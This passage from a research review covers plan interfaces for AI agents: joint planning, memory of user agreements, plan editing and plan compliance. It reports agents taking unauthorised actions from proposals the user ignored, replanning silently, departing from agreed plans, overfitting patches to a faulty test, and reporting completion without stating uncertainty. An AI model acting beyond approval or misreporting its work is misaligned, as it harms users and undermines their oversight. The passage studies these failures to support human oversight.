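The final workbooks were much the same in both modes. In the search tasks, people filtered or sorted by a median of 4.5 columns in Plan Mode and 5 in Act Mode. Budgets made in Act Mode had more sheets and tables but only slightly more kinds of content (a median of 10.5 features, compared with 9). When participants rated each workbook separately, 22 of the 24 were very satisfied with the Plan Mode one and 23 with the Act Mode one.

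Even so, participants preferred Plan Mode on nearly every question about creativity and collaboration. The preference was strong for the budget and schedule but weak for the searches. Nine people who stated many requirements at the start enjoyed Act Mode more. One participant called it "more natural and freestyle" because he could change his mind as he went.

The study counted the workbooks' features, which doesn't show whether the workbooks suited their owners equally well. The sample was small, the tasks were short, and participants received a longer introduction to Plan Mode, which may have affected their opinion of it. Kumar and colleagues also work for the company that sells the product. They worry that the agent decides which topics come up. Participants answered most of its questions, and only 10 of the 24 changed anything in the first plan they saw, so a requirement that the agent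 didn't ask about could easily be missing from the plan.

This result seems at odds with the image study, in which better questions produced better results. But the image assistant generated its picture once, after the last question, whereas the Act Mode users could look at a draft and correct it. When corrections are easy, a late correction can supply the same information as an early question. A payment or a sent message can't easily be corrected, so asking beforehand is much more useful, as with the non-refundable ticket.

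### What the agent remembers of an agreement

When a person and an agent settle something through a question and answer, the agent may have to act on it months later. Many personal agents use a memory system that extracts notes from past conversations and supplies the relevant ones when a new request arrives. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested whether such agents can tell an arrangement the user accepted from one the agent only proposed.

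In one scenario, an assistant announces that from now on it will accept invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. In one version, the user tells it to make that the default. In another, he ignores the proposal and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. Months later, a colleague invites him for birthday drinks on a free evening. The assistant should accept if he approved the default and ask him if he ignored the proposal.

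Chen and colleagues wrote 160 scenarios and gave each of them five histories. In four, the assistant makes a proposal and the user accepts it, ignores it, accepts it only for certain situations, or accepts it and later changes it. In the fifth, the assistant never makes the proposal. Each of the resulting 800 tests draws on 18 conversations spread over two to five months. The main score is the share of matched pairs in which the agent both acts on the accepted proposal and asks about the ignored one, so an agent that always acts or always asks scores zero.

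No combination of the four memory systems and four language models tested scored above 0.23. Models given the complete conversation history instead of notes scored at most 0.14. Two of the memory systems had done well on standard tests of keeping up with a user's changing facts or preferences, scoring 0.75. The language models were small and inexpensive, such as GPT-5.4-mini, and stronger models may do better.

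The errors arose at different stages. Some memory systems left the user's response out of their notes. In one case, the assistant suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors, and the user changed the subject to his passport. The system recorded that he "prefers author-narrated audiobooks", and all four models later bought one without asking. Another system kept the whole exchange but failed to retrieve it, because a reply such as "yes, do that" has no words in common with the later request. Models often acted wrongly even when they had the complete history.

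More information could even make things worse. When Chen and colleagues added the assistant's past proposals to the notes without recording the user's response, one model carried out ignored proposals 53 per cent of the time, up from 26 per cent. Two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, had a similar fault. They recorded between 86 and 100 per cent of the ignored proposals they stored as facts about the user or as confirmed information.

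Recording the status of each proposal helped far more than extra reasoning did. With reasoning switched on, one model scored 0.16 from the complete history and 0.73 when the notes stated whether the user had accepted. Chen and colleagues turned this into a ledger. Each entry lists an arrangement, who proposed it, whether the user accepted it, where it applies, and the dialogue that supports this. For the traveller to Lyon, such a record might contain:

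| Entry | Where it came from | Status | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be in Lyon on Friday | She said so | Stated | Plan for it |
| Likes early trains | The agent's guess from two past bookings | Inferred | Suggest one, but check before paying |
| Always book the cheapest hotel | The agent proposed it, and she agreed for work trips | Accepted for work trips | Apply it to work trips only |
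| Rebook automatically after a cancellation | The agent proposed it, and she changed the subject | Pending | Ask her |

Before an action with consequences, such as a purchase, the software checks the ledger and then the original conversation. This raised the score in all ten combinations tested, to between 0.36 and 0.56. In one, the agent's unauthorised actions fell from 44 to 8 per cent. The agents still mishandled at least one case in roughly half of the pairs. As built, the software also lets an action go ahead if the ledger check itself fails, which is the wrong default for a non-refundable ticket.

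Two people who judged the scenarios independently agreed with the intended action in 88 per cent of cases. They disagreed mostly about whether an agent may act on an unconfirmed arrangement if it says what it has assumed. Counting that as correct raised one agent's score from 0.21 to 0.37. Stating the assumption may be enough when the user can undo the action, but not when the agent has bought a non-refundable ticket.

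People rarely answer an agent's proposal with a clear yes or no. Chen and colleagues examined 395 chatbot proposals about how to proceed. Users explicitly accepted 7 per cent, accepted another 2 per cent with limits, went along with 41 per cent without saying so, and ignored 24 per cent. For example, an assistant offers to register somebody for in-person classes from now on, and she replies, "Email me the schedule and the address." She has accepted this registration but has not agreed to a rule for future ones. Asking "Should I always choose in-person classes?" would interrupt her once, whereas a wrong guess could affect every later booking.

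## Plans that both sides can read and edit

A ledger of accepted arrangements records what carries over from one job to the next. Within a single job, the plan can serve as the shared record if both sides work from the same copy.

An ordinary chat has no such copy. Suppose a woman is organising a workshop, and her agent lists five steps: book a room, confirm the speakers, send the invitations, order lunch, print badges. She replies that the invitations should go out before the speakers confirm, and that nobody needs badges. The agent answers "Done". The plan they have agreed on isn't written down anywhere. She and the language model each have to work it out from the list and her two corrections, and they may arrive at different plans. If she then types "skip step 2", she may mean confirming the speakers, which is second in the only list she can see, but the agent may skip the invitations,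 which it has moved to second place.

A plan that stays on the screen, separate from the chat, gives both sides one current version to work from. "Step 2" means the same line to both, and a change by either appears where the other will look for it. If the plan exists only in the chat, the person can scroll back through its history but has to work out its current state.

A persistent plan is only a presentation in Clark and Brennan's sense, meaning that it has been put forward but not yet accepted as understood. Whether it becomes common ground depends largely on what it shows and what the user sees when something in it changes.

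### What each form shows and hides

Numbered steps are easy to read because they are listed in the order they will be done. But the workshop list doesn't show that ordering lunch has to wait for replies to the invitations, while booking the room doesn't depend on any other step. It also doesn't show which later steps would be affected if a speaker dropped out.

A graph shows directly which tasks in a plan depend on others. Each task is a box, with an arrow to every task that needs its result. A study for *NeuroSync* (2025), a tool for programming with a language model, found that prompts and code, which are both linear, convey branching tasks poorly over several rounds of conversation.

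Graphs also have drawbacks. In *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), 16 people directed a coding agent, some through chat alone and others with a graph of the software project beside the chat. Everyone completed all three tasks correctly. The graph group understood the relationships between parts better, but reported higher mental demand and trusted the agent less. They were also worse at finding exact places in the code, scoring 0.5 out of 5 against 2.0 for the chat group, though with so few people that gap could be due to chance. The graph showed the project's structure, not a plan for future work, so the study is only indirect evidence about plans.

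A map with assignments, like the one in AtomicOrchid, shows where people are and how far they have to go, but not the later steps of the plan.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Magentic-UI* that a plan written as Python code could express anything, including loops and conditions, but that most people would find it harder to understand than one written in sentences.

| Form | Easy to see | Hard to see |
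|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps | The order of work and the wording of each step | Which steps depend on each other, and which could run at the same time |
| Graph of dependent tasks | What each step needs, and what a delay would affect | The detail inside each box, and where to start reading |
| Map with assignments | Who is where, and how far each person is from the task | What happens after the current task |
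| Program | Exact conditions and repetitions | The purpose, for anyone who doesn't read code |

For short plans the choice matters little. On three of the four benchmarks that Mozannar and colleagues used, the median plan had two steps.

### When the plan on the screen differs from the plan inside

Software often works from a different plan than the one it displays. A scheduling algorithm may use hundreds of constraints but show a list of ten activities. The software then has to translate its internal plan into the display and translate the person's edits back into the internal plan. The second translation is harder. Suppose the workshop agent displays "arrange catering" as one line but internally has separate tasks for collecting dietary requirements and placing the order. If the woman deletes the line because a colleague is bringing sandwiches, the agent has to decide whether she still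 wants to know who is allergic to nuts, because her edit doesn't show this.

Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, mostly avoids the translation by giving both sides the same text. Its lead agent, the Orchestrator, writes the plan as a list of steps, each with a title, a line or two of detail, and the name of the agent that will carry it out. If the user asks for a file of recent papers on a topic, step 1 has a web-browsing agent find the papers and step 2 has a coding agent create the file. The user can rewrite the steps, ask for changes in words, or have the whole plan regenerated, and the agents don't start until the user accepts the plan. However, a plain list can't express loops ("repeat until") or conditions ("if the shop is shut").

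A user and an agent can share a plan and still read it differently. After a user edits the plan, the Orchestrator uses a language model to generate an updated version for her to review. During the work, it also writes a new instruction for each agent, based on the current step and its own assessment of progress. When Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use the system for an hour each, four found that it followed plans faithfully, while three were disappointed that it hadn't adopted their changes. One of these three said that it "had a set idea of what it wanted to do". Five people found the plans wordy, with several ideas packed into one step, and three wanted changes to the plan to be more visible.

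The participants still valued planning together, mostly because plans involve personal preferences that the agent couldn't guess. They gave the system 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, but only 41.7 per cent agreed that they would like to use it frequently.

Mozannar and colleagues also tested how much a knowledgeable partner helps, using a language model to simulate the user. On 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks for general-purpose agents, Magentic-UI completed 30.3 per cent working alone and 51.9 per cent with a simulated user who had a human-written plan for each question. The simulated user commented on the plan, helped when asked, and supplied the final answer if the system failed to, which happened in 18 per cent of the tasks. The extra knowledge was useful, but the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from better plans.

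When Kumar and colleagues built Plan Mode for Excel, they first gave a single agent instructions for both planning and editing. It sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet while planning or rewrite the plan while working, so they split it into a planning agent and a working agent. The working agent can read the agreed plan and mark each step as pending, in progress or done, but it cannot change the steps.

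### Dividing the steps between person and agent

The plans above mostly describe the agent's work. In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) wanted plans to include the person's work too. They interviewed nine doctoral students, who were happy to hand over literature searches but wanted to do the higher-level reasoning themselves. One said that the tinkering gave her ideas.

Cocoa is a document editor with an agent inside it. A researcher highlights a question in her project notes, and the agent reads the notes and proposes several plans. She picks one, and it becomes an editable list in the document. A switch beside each step assigns it to her or to the agent. She might have the agent search for papers, then choose the most important ones herself.

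She can then run the whole plan or one step at a time. When the agent finishes a search, she opens the result, deletes irrelevant papers and adds ones it missed, and the later steps use her corrected list. The agent waits at any step assigned to her, so the switch shows both sides who does each step and where the agent must pause. She can go back at any point, change a step and run it again. If her edit makes the later steps incoherent, Cocoa replaces them.

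Sixteen researchers each used Cocoa for one question from their own work and an ordinary chat window for another. Both ran on GPT-4o with the same search tools. The median rating for how easily people could steer the system was 4 out of 5 for Cocoa and 3 for chat, and no participant rated Cocoa lower. Ratings for ease of use (4 and 4.5) and general usefulness (3.5 for both) did not differ significantly. People spent 54 per cent of the chat session only reading output, compared with 34 per cent of the Cocoa session, where they spent more time correcting results.

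The comparison doesn't show which feature helped, because chat had no visible plan, no assignments and no step-by-step execution. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a third condition with an editable plan but no step-by-step execution would have been useful.

In the laboratory, most participants gave every step to the agent, including those that Cocoa had reserved for them. Some were curious how it would do, and one said he had too little time to do steps himself. Seven of the sixteen then used Cocoa for a week on real projects, and they kept more steps for themselves, including deciding on strategy, developing arguments, reading closely, and stating what was new about the research. One usually kept the last step because it concerned the main innovation, saying "I don't trust the agent" with that. These seven were volunteers who had presumably liked the system, but the change suggests that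 people need some experience with an agent before they can divide work with it sensibly.

The field study also found that the user and the agent could both read the steps of a shared plan, but only the agent had access to the information that had shaped them. One participant couldn't tell whether the agent was drawing on his other plans when it wrote a new one. The agent was, but the document didn't show it. Three others asked to see what background information each step used.

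### Three choices in every edit

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sorts the edits people can make to a plan along three dimensions. The first is whether the person changes the plan directly (a structural edit) or describes the change in words for a language model to make (a semantic edit). The second is whether the edit covers the whole plan or only a selected part. The third is whether the edit is low-level, such as adding a box or redrawing an arrow, or high-level, such as merging several steps into one or splitting a step in two.

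Their prototype, AMBIPOM, shows a plan as a graph next to a chat panel. Let P₀ be the current plan, S₀ a part of it that the user has selected, and Δ her edit. The new plan P′ is then

P′ = apply_ops(P₀, Δ) for a structural edit

P′ = planner(P₀, Δ) for a comment on the whole plan

P′ = planner(S₀, Δ) ⊕ (P₀ \ S₀) for a comment on the selected part

In the first case, ordinary software carries out the operations exactly. If the workshop organiser deletes the badges, nothing else in the plan changes. In the second, the language model receives the entire plan with her comment ("make this cheaper") and writes a new one. In the third, it rewrites only the part she selected, and the software fits the result (⊕) into the untouched remainder (P₀ \ S₀). The new part must take the same inputs and produce the same outputs as the old one to fit.

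He and colleagues tested this on 13 people from one industrial research laboratory, most of whom used language models constantly. Each person repaired plans for eight questions, such as the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter books. They used a basic version with whole-plan comments and low-level edits for four questions, and a full version with every kind of edit for the other four. The extra options did not improve the results. Participants reached the right answer in 71 per cent of tasks with the basic version and 64 per cent with the full one, a difference of four tasks out of 52, and took almost the same time with each. They found the full version's structural editing less tiring, but they performed more operations, 45 per task against 30.

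Participants rarely kept to one kind of edit. In a typical round, they wrote a comment to make a broad change, made small repairs by hand, and then did a test run. They felt that manual edits matched their intentions better than comments did, but nobody named manual editing as their favourite method. They described a trade-off between effort and risk. One compared replanning the whole graph to "rolling a dice" and avoided it for fear that it would, in the researchers' paraphrase, "blow up their plan". Splitting and merging boxes with the language model's help was a popular compromise because it changed only the chosen boxes.

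Their comments were also specific. In 169 of 178 messages, they told the planner what to do ("split this node"), and in only 9 did they describe what was wrong. A command is quick to check, but it leaves out the purpose, as did the request for a "presentation" in Klein and colleagues' Vienna case.

Participants checked the output less as the sessions went on. Early on, they recalculated figures and opened intermediate results. Later, tired and wanting to finish, they often accepted output that looked plausible. Their trust ratings rose from 3.6 on a seven-point scale before the study to 5.5 afterwards, but the rise is hard to interpret because the ratings come from different questions, one about language models' accuracy in general and one about the splitting and merging functions. The researchers observed the decline in checking but give no count of it. Still, it occurred among experienced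 users who said they usually verified what language models told them, in sessions that lasted three hours at most.

### Revising part of a plan or all of it

The participants' fear of whole-plan revision was only partly justified. He and colleagues wrote 200 correct plans and damaged them in known ways to make 1,150 broken ones, each with an instruction for repairing the damage. A language model then carried out each instruction in four ways: rewriting the whole plan, rewriting the affected part without seeing the rest, rewriting that part with the full plan as background, and listing small edits for ordinary software to apply.

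For the plans that solved arithmetic problems, they could also run the repaired plan and check its answer:

| Repair needed | Whole plan rewritten | Part rewritten | Part rewritten, full plan as background | List of edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a missing step | 86% | 13% | 38% | 27% |
| Correct a step's description | 86% | 90% | 88% | 91% |
| Give a step to another agent | 86% | 80% | 72% | 86% |
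| Merge two successive steps | 86% | 86% | 90% | 37% |
| Merge two parallel steps | 76% | 2% | 40% | 17% |
| Average | 84% | 55% | 66% | 55% |

These figures leave out revisions that the software couldn't fit into the plan. This happened most often with lists of edits, because each edit depends on the model keeping track of what the earlier ones did. The software rejected 53 of 250 edit lists. If those count as failures, edit lists led to a right answer in about 44 per cent of cases.

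Rewriting part of a plan works well when the fault lies inside one step. It fails when the repair changes how steps connect, because the model is given only the selected boxes and not what the rest of the plan needs from them. In the workshop plan, the organiser could safely select "order lunch" and ask for vegetarian food. If she instead asked the agent to add a step there that collects dietary needs, the new step might not be connected to the invitations, where the question belongs. Relaxing the rule about inputs and outputs lowered the accuracy of partial rewriting to 19 per cent, because changes then spilled into the connections with the rest of the plan.

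He and colleagues also collected 51 faulty plans that an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had produced on its own. Whole-plan revision repaired 16 of the 26 arithmetic plans among them, and partial revision repaired none. A language model played the user and was bad at selecting the faulty region, which put partial revision at a disadvantage. Many of the faults were also spread across a plan, so there was no single region to select.

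Whole-plan revision is more reliable than partial revision, but it may change steps the person has already read and understood. Partial revision, by construction, changed only the steps it was asked to change. Whole-plan revision left between 97 and 100 per cent of the other steps unchanged, depending on the repair. At the lowest of these rates, if a plan had ten steps that a person never asked to change, about one of them would be altered after four revisions, and she wouldn't know which one. To be sure she still understood the plan, she would have to reread it after every revision, and the later sessions in the user study suggest that she would soon stop. The benchmark's instructions named the exact steps to change, and vaguer requests, such as "make this cheaper", may lead to more unrequested changes.

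The dilemma would ease if the language model rewrote the whole plan and ordinary software then showed only the differences between the old and new versions. A participant in He and colleagues' study asked for this kind of visual comparison, and the researchers recommend previews of how an edit would change the graph.

*Plover* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that operates ordinary programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. In an early trial with six people, users had trouble understanding proposed plans and revisions. The finished system shows each proposal beside the current plan, with a short summary of the changed steps, and never overwrites the current plan with a new one. It labels the plan as a draft, a proposal or locked. A branching history keeps every approved version and the reason for each revision.

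Plover also has a firm rule about the past. It treats a plan as a pair (C, U), where C holds the completed steps and U those still to come. However the planner revises the plan at time t, it must keep

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ

so a revision can never rewrite the record of what the agent has done. The evaluation measured whether an expert could rescue failing tasks, and did not test whether ordinary users understood revisions better with these displays.

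A designer could extend the same rule to steps that the person has approved but the agent has not yet carried out, as the "keep" box in AtomicOrchid did. The planner could still revise everything else at once, but if it found no good plan without changing a protected step, it would have to ask the person.

Comparing versions can still miss a step whose consequences change while its wording stays the same. If the organiser extends the invitations to partners, "order lunch for everyone who accepts" reads as before but could cost twice as much, and a text comparison would highlight only the invitations. If the plan is a graph, software can follow the arrows from the changed step and mark everything that depends on it.

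### How much people edit when they can

People like having the option to edit a plan, but many don't use it or make only limited changes. In Kumar and colleagues' study, 14 of the 24 participants spoke well of being able to change the plan directly in its pane, but only 2 did so. In the Cocoa laboratory study, participants edited 28 of the 86 plan steps, reassigned 15, added 12 and deleted 4. Magentic-UI's users often edited the plan before starting, but mainly to add preferences.

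The studies suggest several reasons. Some plans needed little correction, particularly where the agent had asked good questions first. Many people would also rather type a request than rearrange a list, and most of Kumar and colleagues' participants who changed the first plan did so through the chat. New users may not know enough to object. One Magentic-UI user called herself "quite lenient on the plans" because she did not yet know exactly how the system worked.

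Some users skip the plan and go straight to the result. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), researchers watched 12 people use a writing assistant that produced a plan and then a draft. Four read the plan first and used it to judge the draft, five went straight to the draft, and three consulted the plan only now and then. Skipping the plan is reasonable for a short text, which is easy to change, but not when the plan ends in a payment.

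An untouched plan, like a click on "approve", is therefore weak evidence that anyone has read it.

### Plan files in software repositories

Programmers can share plans in a repository, where a team already keeps its code and a history of every saved change, known as a commit. Coding tools such as Cursor and Claude Code can write a plan as a text file, which the developer reviews, edits and approves before the agent starts work. If the developer commits the file, colleagues can read it, and so can agents that weren't part of the original conversation.

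Few public repositories contain plan files for AI coding agents. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2026 search of 36,710 public repositories that found 85 plan files in 10 of them. One repository held 66 of the files, and a single developer had contributed 64 of those. The search covered only the folders that the tools conventionally use, and it missed plans that were stored elsewhere, deleted, or left on developers' own machines. Cursor's planning feature was also only about seven months old at the time.

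The 85 plans averaged 876 words. They most often contained the steps to carry out (54 plans), the files and locations to change (46), and the tests that would show the work was complete (40). One plan, for moving a project to a new automated testing service, listed the files involved and required proof that the new service worked before anyone retired the old one. Abubakar and colleagues suggest that a plan without all three kinds of information is probably too vague to act on, so a reviewer can check for these first. None of the plans was mainly about clarifying requirements or exploring designs, so their authors had apparently settled what to build by the time the plans reached the repository.

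As shared records, the files have two weaknesses. They rarely show who contributed what. Some commits name an AI tool as co-author, but the history doesn't show whether the agent drafted the plan, whether the developer changed it, or whether anyone used it. The files also go out of date. Of the 85, 78 were never changed after the commit that added them, and Abubakar and colleagues describe most of the files as "ephemeral task records". An agent may well depart from its plan for good reasons. A developer who later finds that the code and the plan disagree can't tell from an unrevised file whether the work went wrong or the plan changed in a conversation that nobody saved.

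## Keeping people and agents aware of each other during execution

A plan that goes out of date during the work can immediately mislead both the person and the agent. Suppose the workshop organiser and her agent agreed on Monday that it would book Room 2, send the invitations, wait for replies and then order lunch. By Wednesday, the plan on her screen could be wrong for any of four reasons.

The world may have changed, for example because the university closed Room 2 for repairs. The agent may have replanned without telling her, booking a room across town and rewriting the invitation. It may have departed from the plan by ordering lunch before the replies came in. Or she may have changed something herself, such as moving a talk to the afternoon during a phone call, while the agent's record still has it in the morning.

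Software can detect the early lunch order by comparing the agent's actions with its plan. That check misses a silent replan, because the agent's actions match its new plan. To catch it, the software has to compare the new plan with the last version the organiser approved. The phone call does not appear in the plan or the agent's log, so the agent can learn of it only if the organiser mentions it or the software can observe its effects, for instance in her calendar.

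### What collaborators keep track of

Researchers who study software for remote teamwork have described what people need to know about each other while they work. Gutwin and Greenberg (2001), in *A Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness for Real-Time Groupware*, define workspace awareness as an up-to-date understanding of how another person is interacting with a shared workspace. They had in mind two to five people at a surface such as a whiteboard, and they sorted the information into questions about who, what and where. The same questions apply to a person and a planning agent, in both directions:

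| Question | What the person needs to know about the agent | What the agent needs to know about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Who (presence, identity, authorship) | Whether an agent is running, which one, and which changes it made | Whether she is there, and which changes are hers |
| What (action, intention, artefact) | What it is doing, which step that serves, and which file or booking it is changing | What she is editing, and whether she means it as a correction or as separate work |
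| Where (location, gaze, view, reach) | Which program it is using, which documents it has read, and what its permissions let it change | Which part of the plan she is looking at, and what she can still change |
| What next | Its next steps, and whether it will wait for her | What she is about to do |

"Reach" means the area in which somebody can change things. Gutwin and Greenberg note that it can be larger than the area the person can see. For an agent, the difference may be very large. An agent with access to the organiser's email can send invitations while her screen shows a list of rooms. "Gaze" also needs reinterpreting for agents. If a colleague reads a contract at the table, the organiser can see how far he has got. When an agent opens one, the software may pass only the first few pages to the language model without showing her that it has done so.

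People pick up much of this information without asking for it. In one of Gutwin and Greenberg's examples, an aircraft captain reaches across the cockpit to lower the landing gear, and the first officer knows from the movement that the gear has been lowered. In another, from a study of flight crews, pilots spent over 60 per cent of their time looking at their partner's display while the partner was operating it. People also learn from changes to objects. An air traffic controller who sees an aircraft's status change from "approaching" to "landed" can infer what a colleague has just done. People also talk to nobody in particular as they work, as when volunteers laying out a newspaper page announced things like "I'm going to cut this article".

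When an agent changes a booking through a web service, people have no physical movement to watch, and the change may take less than a second. The designer therefore has to add signals that show what the agent is doing, such as a moving cursor or a line of text like "comparing rooms for 40 people".

Gutwin and Greenberg's definition includes what others will do next, but their detailed lists cover only the present and the past. They left out the future because people have to infer it, and they doubted that designers could support that inference. An agent, however, may have a stored plan, and software can display its next steps. This helps the person only if the agent follows the plan.

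### How closely agents keep to a plan

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, which uses a language model to fix bugs in real software projects. Its standard instructions contain a four-phase plan: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. The researchers tested four language models with this plan, with no plan, and with six variations. Nobody had discussed or approved these plans, so the study measures how well agents follow instructions, which may differ from how well they keep an agreement with a user.

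They scored each run in three ways and combined the scores:

coverage = planned phases that the agent performed ÷ all planned phases

order = planned phases that first appear in the right order ÷ all planned phases

fidelity = planned phases ÷ all phases that were either planned or performed

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

An agent that finds the code, patches it and submits the result without any tests scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, which gives a compliance of 0.63. An agent that completes all four phases in order and also runs the project's existing tests scores 1, 1 and 0.8, or 0.93 overall, because useful extra work counts as a departure.

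The models departed from the standard plan in different ways, and DeepSeek-R1 complied least. Devstral-small consistently followed the phases in order but added other work, such as running existing tests. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing easy bugs and followed the plan more closely for hard ones. DeepSeek-V3 rarely did anything outside the plan but often skipped or reordered phases.

One likely reason is that the plan appears at the start of a conversation that then fills up with files and error messages. Liu and colleagues therefore tried repeating the plan every five steps. Even then, three of the four models skipped a substantial share of it:

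| Model, with the plan repeated every five steps | Planned phases performed when it fixed the bug | Planned phases performed when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 99% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81% | 80% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61% | 28% |

The reminders improved compliance only for DeepSeek-V3, but all four models fixed more bugs with them. Liu and colleagues attribute the bug-fixing gains to reminders keeping agents from drifting into side issues, such as exploring unrelated folders. If so, a reminder can help an agent stay on task without making its next step easier for a person to predict.

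Overall, the models did worse with a plan that was missing a phase than with no plan. Without a plan, Devstral-small tried to reproduce most bugs and GPT-5 mini tried to reproduce some. When the plan listed every phase except reproduction, both models tried to reproduce bugs less consistently than they did without a plan, and they fixed notably fewer bugs. They apparently treated the omission as an instruction to skip that phase. Leaving out validation hurt GPT-5 mini's results badly but DeepSeek-V3's only slightly.

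DeepSeek-R1's results make the overall finding look worse than it otherwise might. Without the reproduction phase, the model produced badly formatted commands in 349 of its runs, which caused repeated errors and ended the runs early. The same thing happened in 413 runs when the researchers only added a summary at the end of the plan. These failures look like a fragile model's reaction to changed instructions, so they are weak evidence about the quality of the plans.

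In joint planning, a person who deletes a step may remove more than she intended. The workshop organiser might delete "check the guest numbers" to shorten the plan, assuming that any competent assistant would check them anyway. The agent may then skip the check, even though it would have made it without any plan.

Departing from the plan sometimes helps, so strict compliance would be a poor goal. When Liu and colleagues told agents to patch the code before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small often reproduced it first anyway, which makes more sense for a model that relies on the reproduction test. Without a plan, each model also fixed 11 to 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with the standard plan. In the cases the researchers inspected, the plan had led the model to write a faulty test, and the model then kept revising its patch to pass that test. Most of these gains may be luck, because only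 4 to 16 per model held up across repeated runs. Runs that fixed the bug followed the plan significantly more closely for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but not for the other two models.

Liu and colleagues suggest monitoring compliance during the work rather than trying to maximise it. Even a useful departure from the plan can leave the person with the wrong idea of what is happening, so the agent should report it even when the agent doesn't need permission.

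The study is a limited guide to everyday planning. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may follow plans more closely. The score also covers only broad phases, so it would reflect that an agent had ordered lunch before the replies arrived, but not that it had ordered from the wrong caterer. Compliance was 13 per cent lower on average on a harder set of problems, where agents often kept searching and patching and never reached validation. That comparison covers only 31 bugs, but it suggests that agents may depart from their plans most when the work is difficult, which is also when a person is likely to be watching the plan for signs of trouble.

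### Making a new plan visible

When an agent has to change its plan, the person needs to see the change before it takes effect. Venkatesan and colleagues therefore designed Plover, their screen-operating agent, to present every change of plan as a proposal.

An imagined example shows why people and agents need to be aware of each other during execution. A compliance analyst asks an agent to copy figures from a spreadsheet and a report into a long online form. An unexpected dialog box appears, and the agent deals with it without showing what it changed. Later it types a figure into the wrong field. The analyst can see the error but has no precise way to point to it, so she types a correction, and the agent regenerates the whole workflow. Finally, it reports that it has finished, without mentioning any uncertainty.

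In Plover, a replan can start in two ways. One is automatic, when the agent appears to be stuck. For example, an agent may keep clicking a "Submit" button that doesn't work because a required field is empty. Plover starts the replan only if it sees both repeated clicks and an unchanged screen, since either can occur when the agent isn't stuck. A slow website may need a second click, and the screen may stay the same while a file loads.

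To detect repetition, it reduces each action to a type, such as click, scroll or wait, and looks for sequences that recur too often. To detect an unchanged screen, it computes a short code hₜ from the screenshot at each step t, in such a way that similar images produce similar codes. It then counts the positions at which successive codes differ:

dₜ = Hamming(hₜ, hₜ₋₁)

If the screen has barely changed for several steps (dₜ stays below a threshold τ) and the agent is repeating itself, Plover stops the current step, marks it as failed and proposes a recovery step with a short reason. An agent that makes steady progress on the wrong task will not trigger this check, because its actions vary and the screen keeps changing.

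A person has to catch that kind of error, and she can start a replan by typing an instruction, editing the remaining steps or drawing on the screenshot. Drawing helps when words are ambiguous. On a form with several similar menus, "use the other dropdown" could mean any of them, while a circle around one menu leaves little doubt. All six participants in an early trial found drawing more precise than language for this purpose, although several were unsure how their marks would affect the plan.

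Plover calculates the smallest rectangle that encloses the marks and sends it to the planner with the annotated screenshot. The planner then makes the smallest change that fits the correction, revising one pending step, a short sequence of them or, if necessary, everything that remains. Plover first displays a banner confirming that it received the drawing, then shows the proposed change. In Clark and Brennan's terms, the banner is only an acknowledgement. The proposal is much better evidence of understanding because it shows how the planner interpreted the drawing, and the user can reject it if the interpretation is wrong.

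To find out whether such corrections can rescue failing work, Venkatesan and colleagues took 38 computer tasks that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had reportedly failed in an earlier evaluation. They first let Plover attempt all of them without help. It failed 16 and partly completed 10. They then ran those 26 again, with a person intervening:

| Programs used | Tasks not completed without help | Completed with help | Partly completed with help | Still failed |
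|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Spreadsheet | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Word processor | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Several programs | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 26 | 17 | 6 | 3 |

In total, 23 tasks improved, with an average of 2.04 interventions each. A typed correction took under 15 seconds, an edit to the plan under 20 and a drawing under 30.

The paper's first author, who had helped build Plover and knew how it tended to fail, made the interventions. Venkatesan and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound on what such corrections can achieve, and they did not aim to measure what ordinary users would achieve. An ordinary user would have to notice the error, work out its cause and choose a correction, perhaps while doing something else. The times cover making a correction, so they probably understate the attention supervision requires.

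The experiment also lacks a second unaided attempt at the 26 tasks. Plover completed the other 12 of the original 38 without help, even though the researchers had chosen all 38 because the same model had failed them before. Some of that success may come from Plover's design, but language models also give different results from one run to the next, so Plover might have completed a few of the 26 on a second try.

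Local corrections did not recover the three remaining tasks. The agent had drifted from its goal in 12 of the 26 tasks, and in four of those the drift began with a faulty plan. Two of the three unrecovered tasks were among these four. By the time anyone intervened, errors had spread through interdependent steps, so correcting one step could not repair the rest. Plover never rewrites completed steps, so it can't hide such damage, but a faulty plan needs correction before the agent starts.

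Plover lets a user take control of the mouse and keyboard and do part of the task herself, but it doesn't update the plan to show what she did. If she fills in a field by hand, the plan may still list that field as work for the agent.

### When the person changes something

In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this gap with professional designers who worked alongside an agent in Figma, a program for designing web pages and app screens. A small character showed the agent's position on the shared canvas, and the agent's changes appeared as it made them. Designers gave it spoken instructions and could click on an object to show what they meant by "this".

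In the first study, ten designers each produced a section of a web page and then a whole page. All ten could anticipate the agent's next steps, and some used the time to prepare. One saw the direction the agent was taking with the top of a page and began collecting reference images for the next section. Watching also made the designers want to join in by reusing unfinished pieces, helping with related elements, or making a change to demonstrate it.

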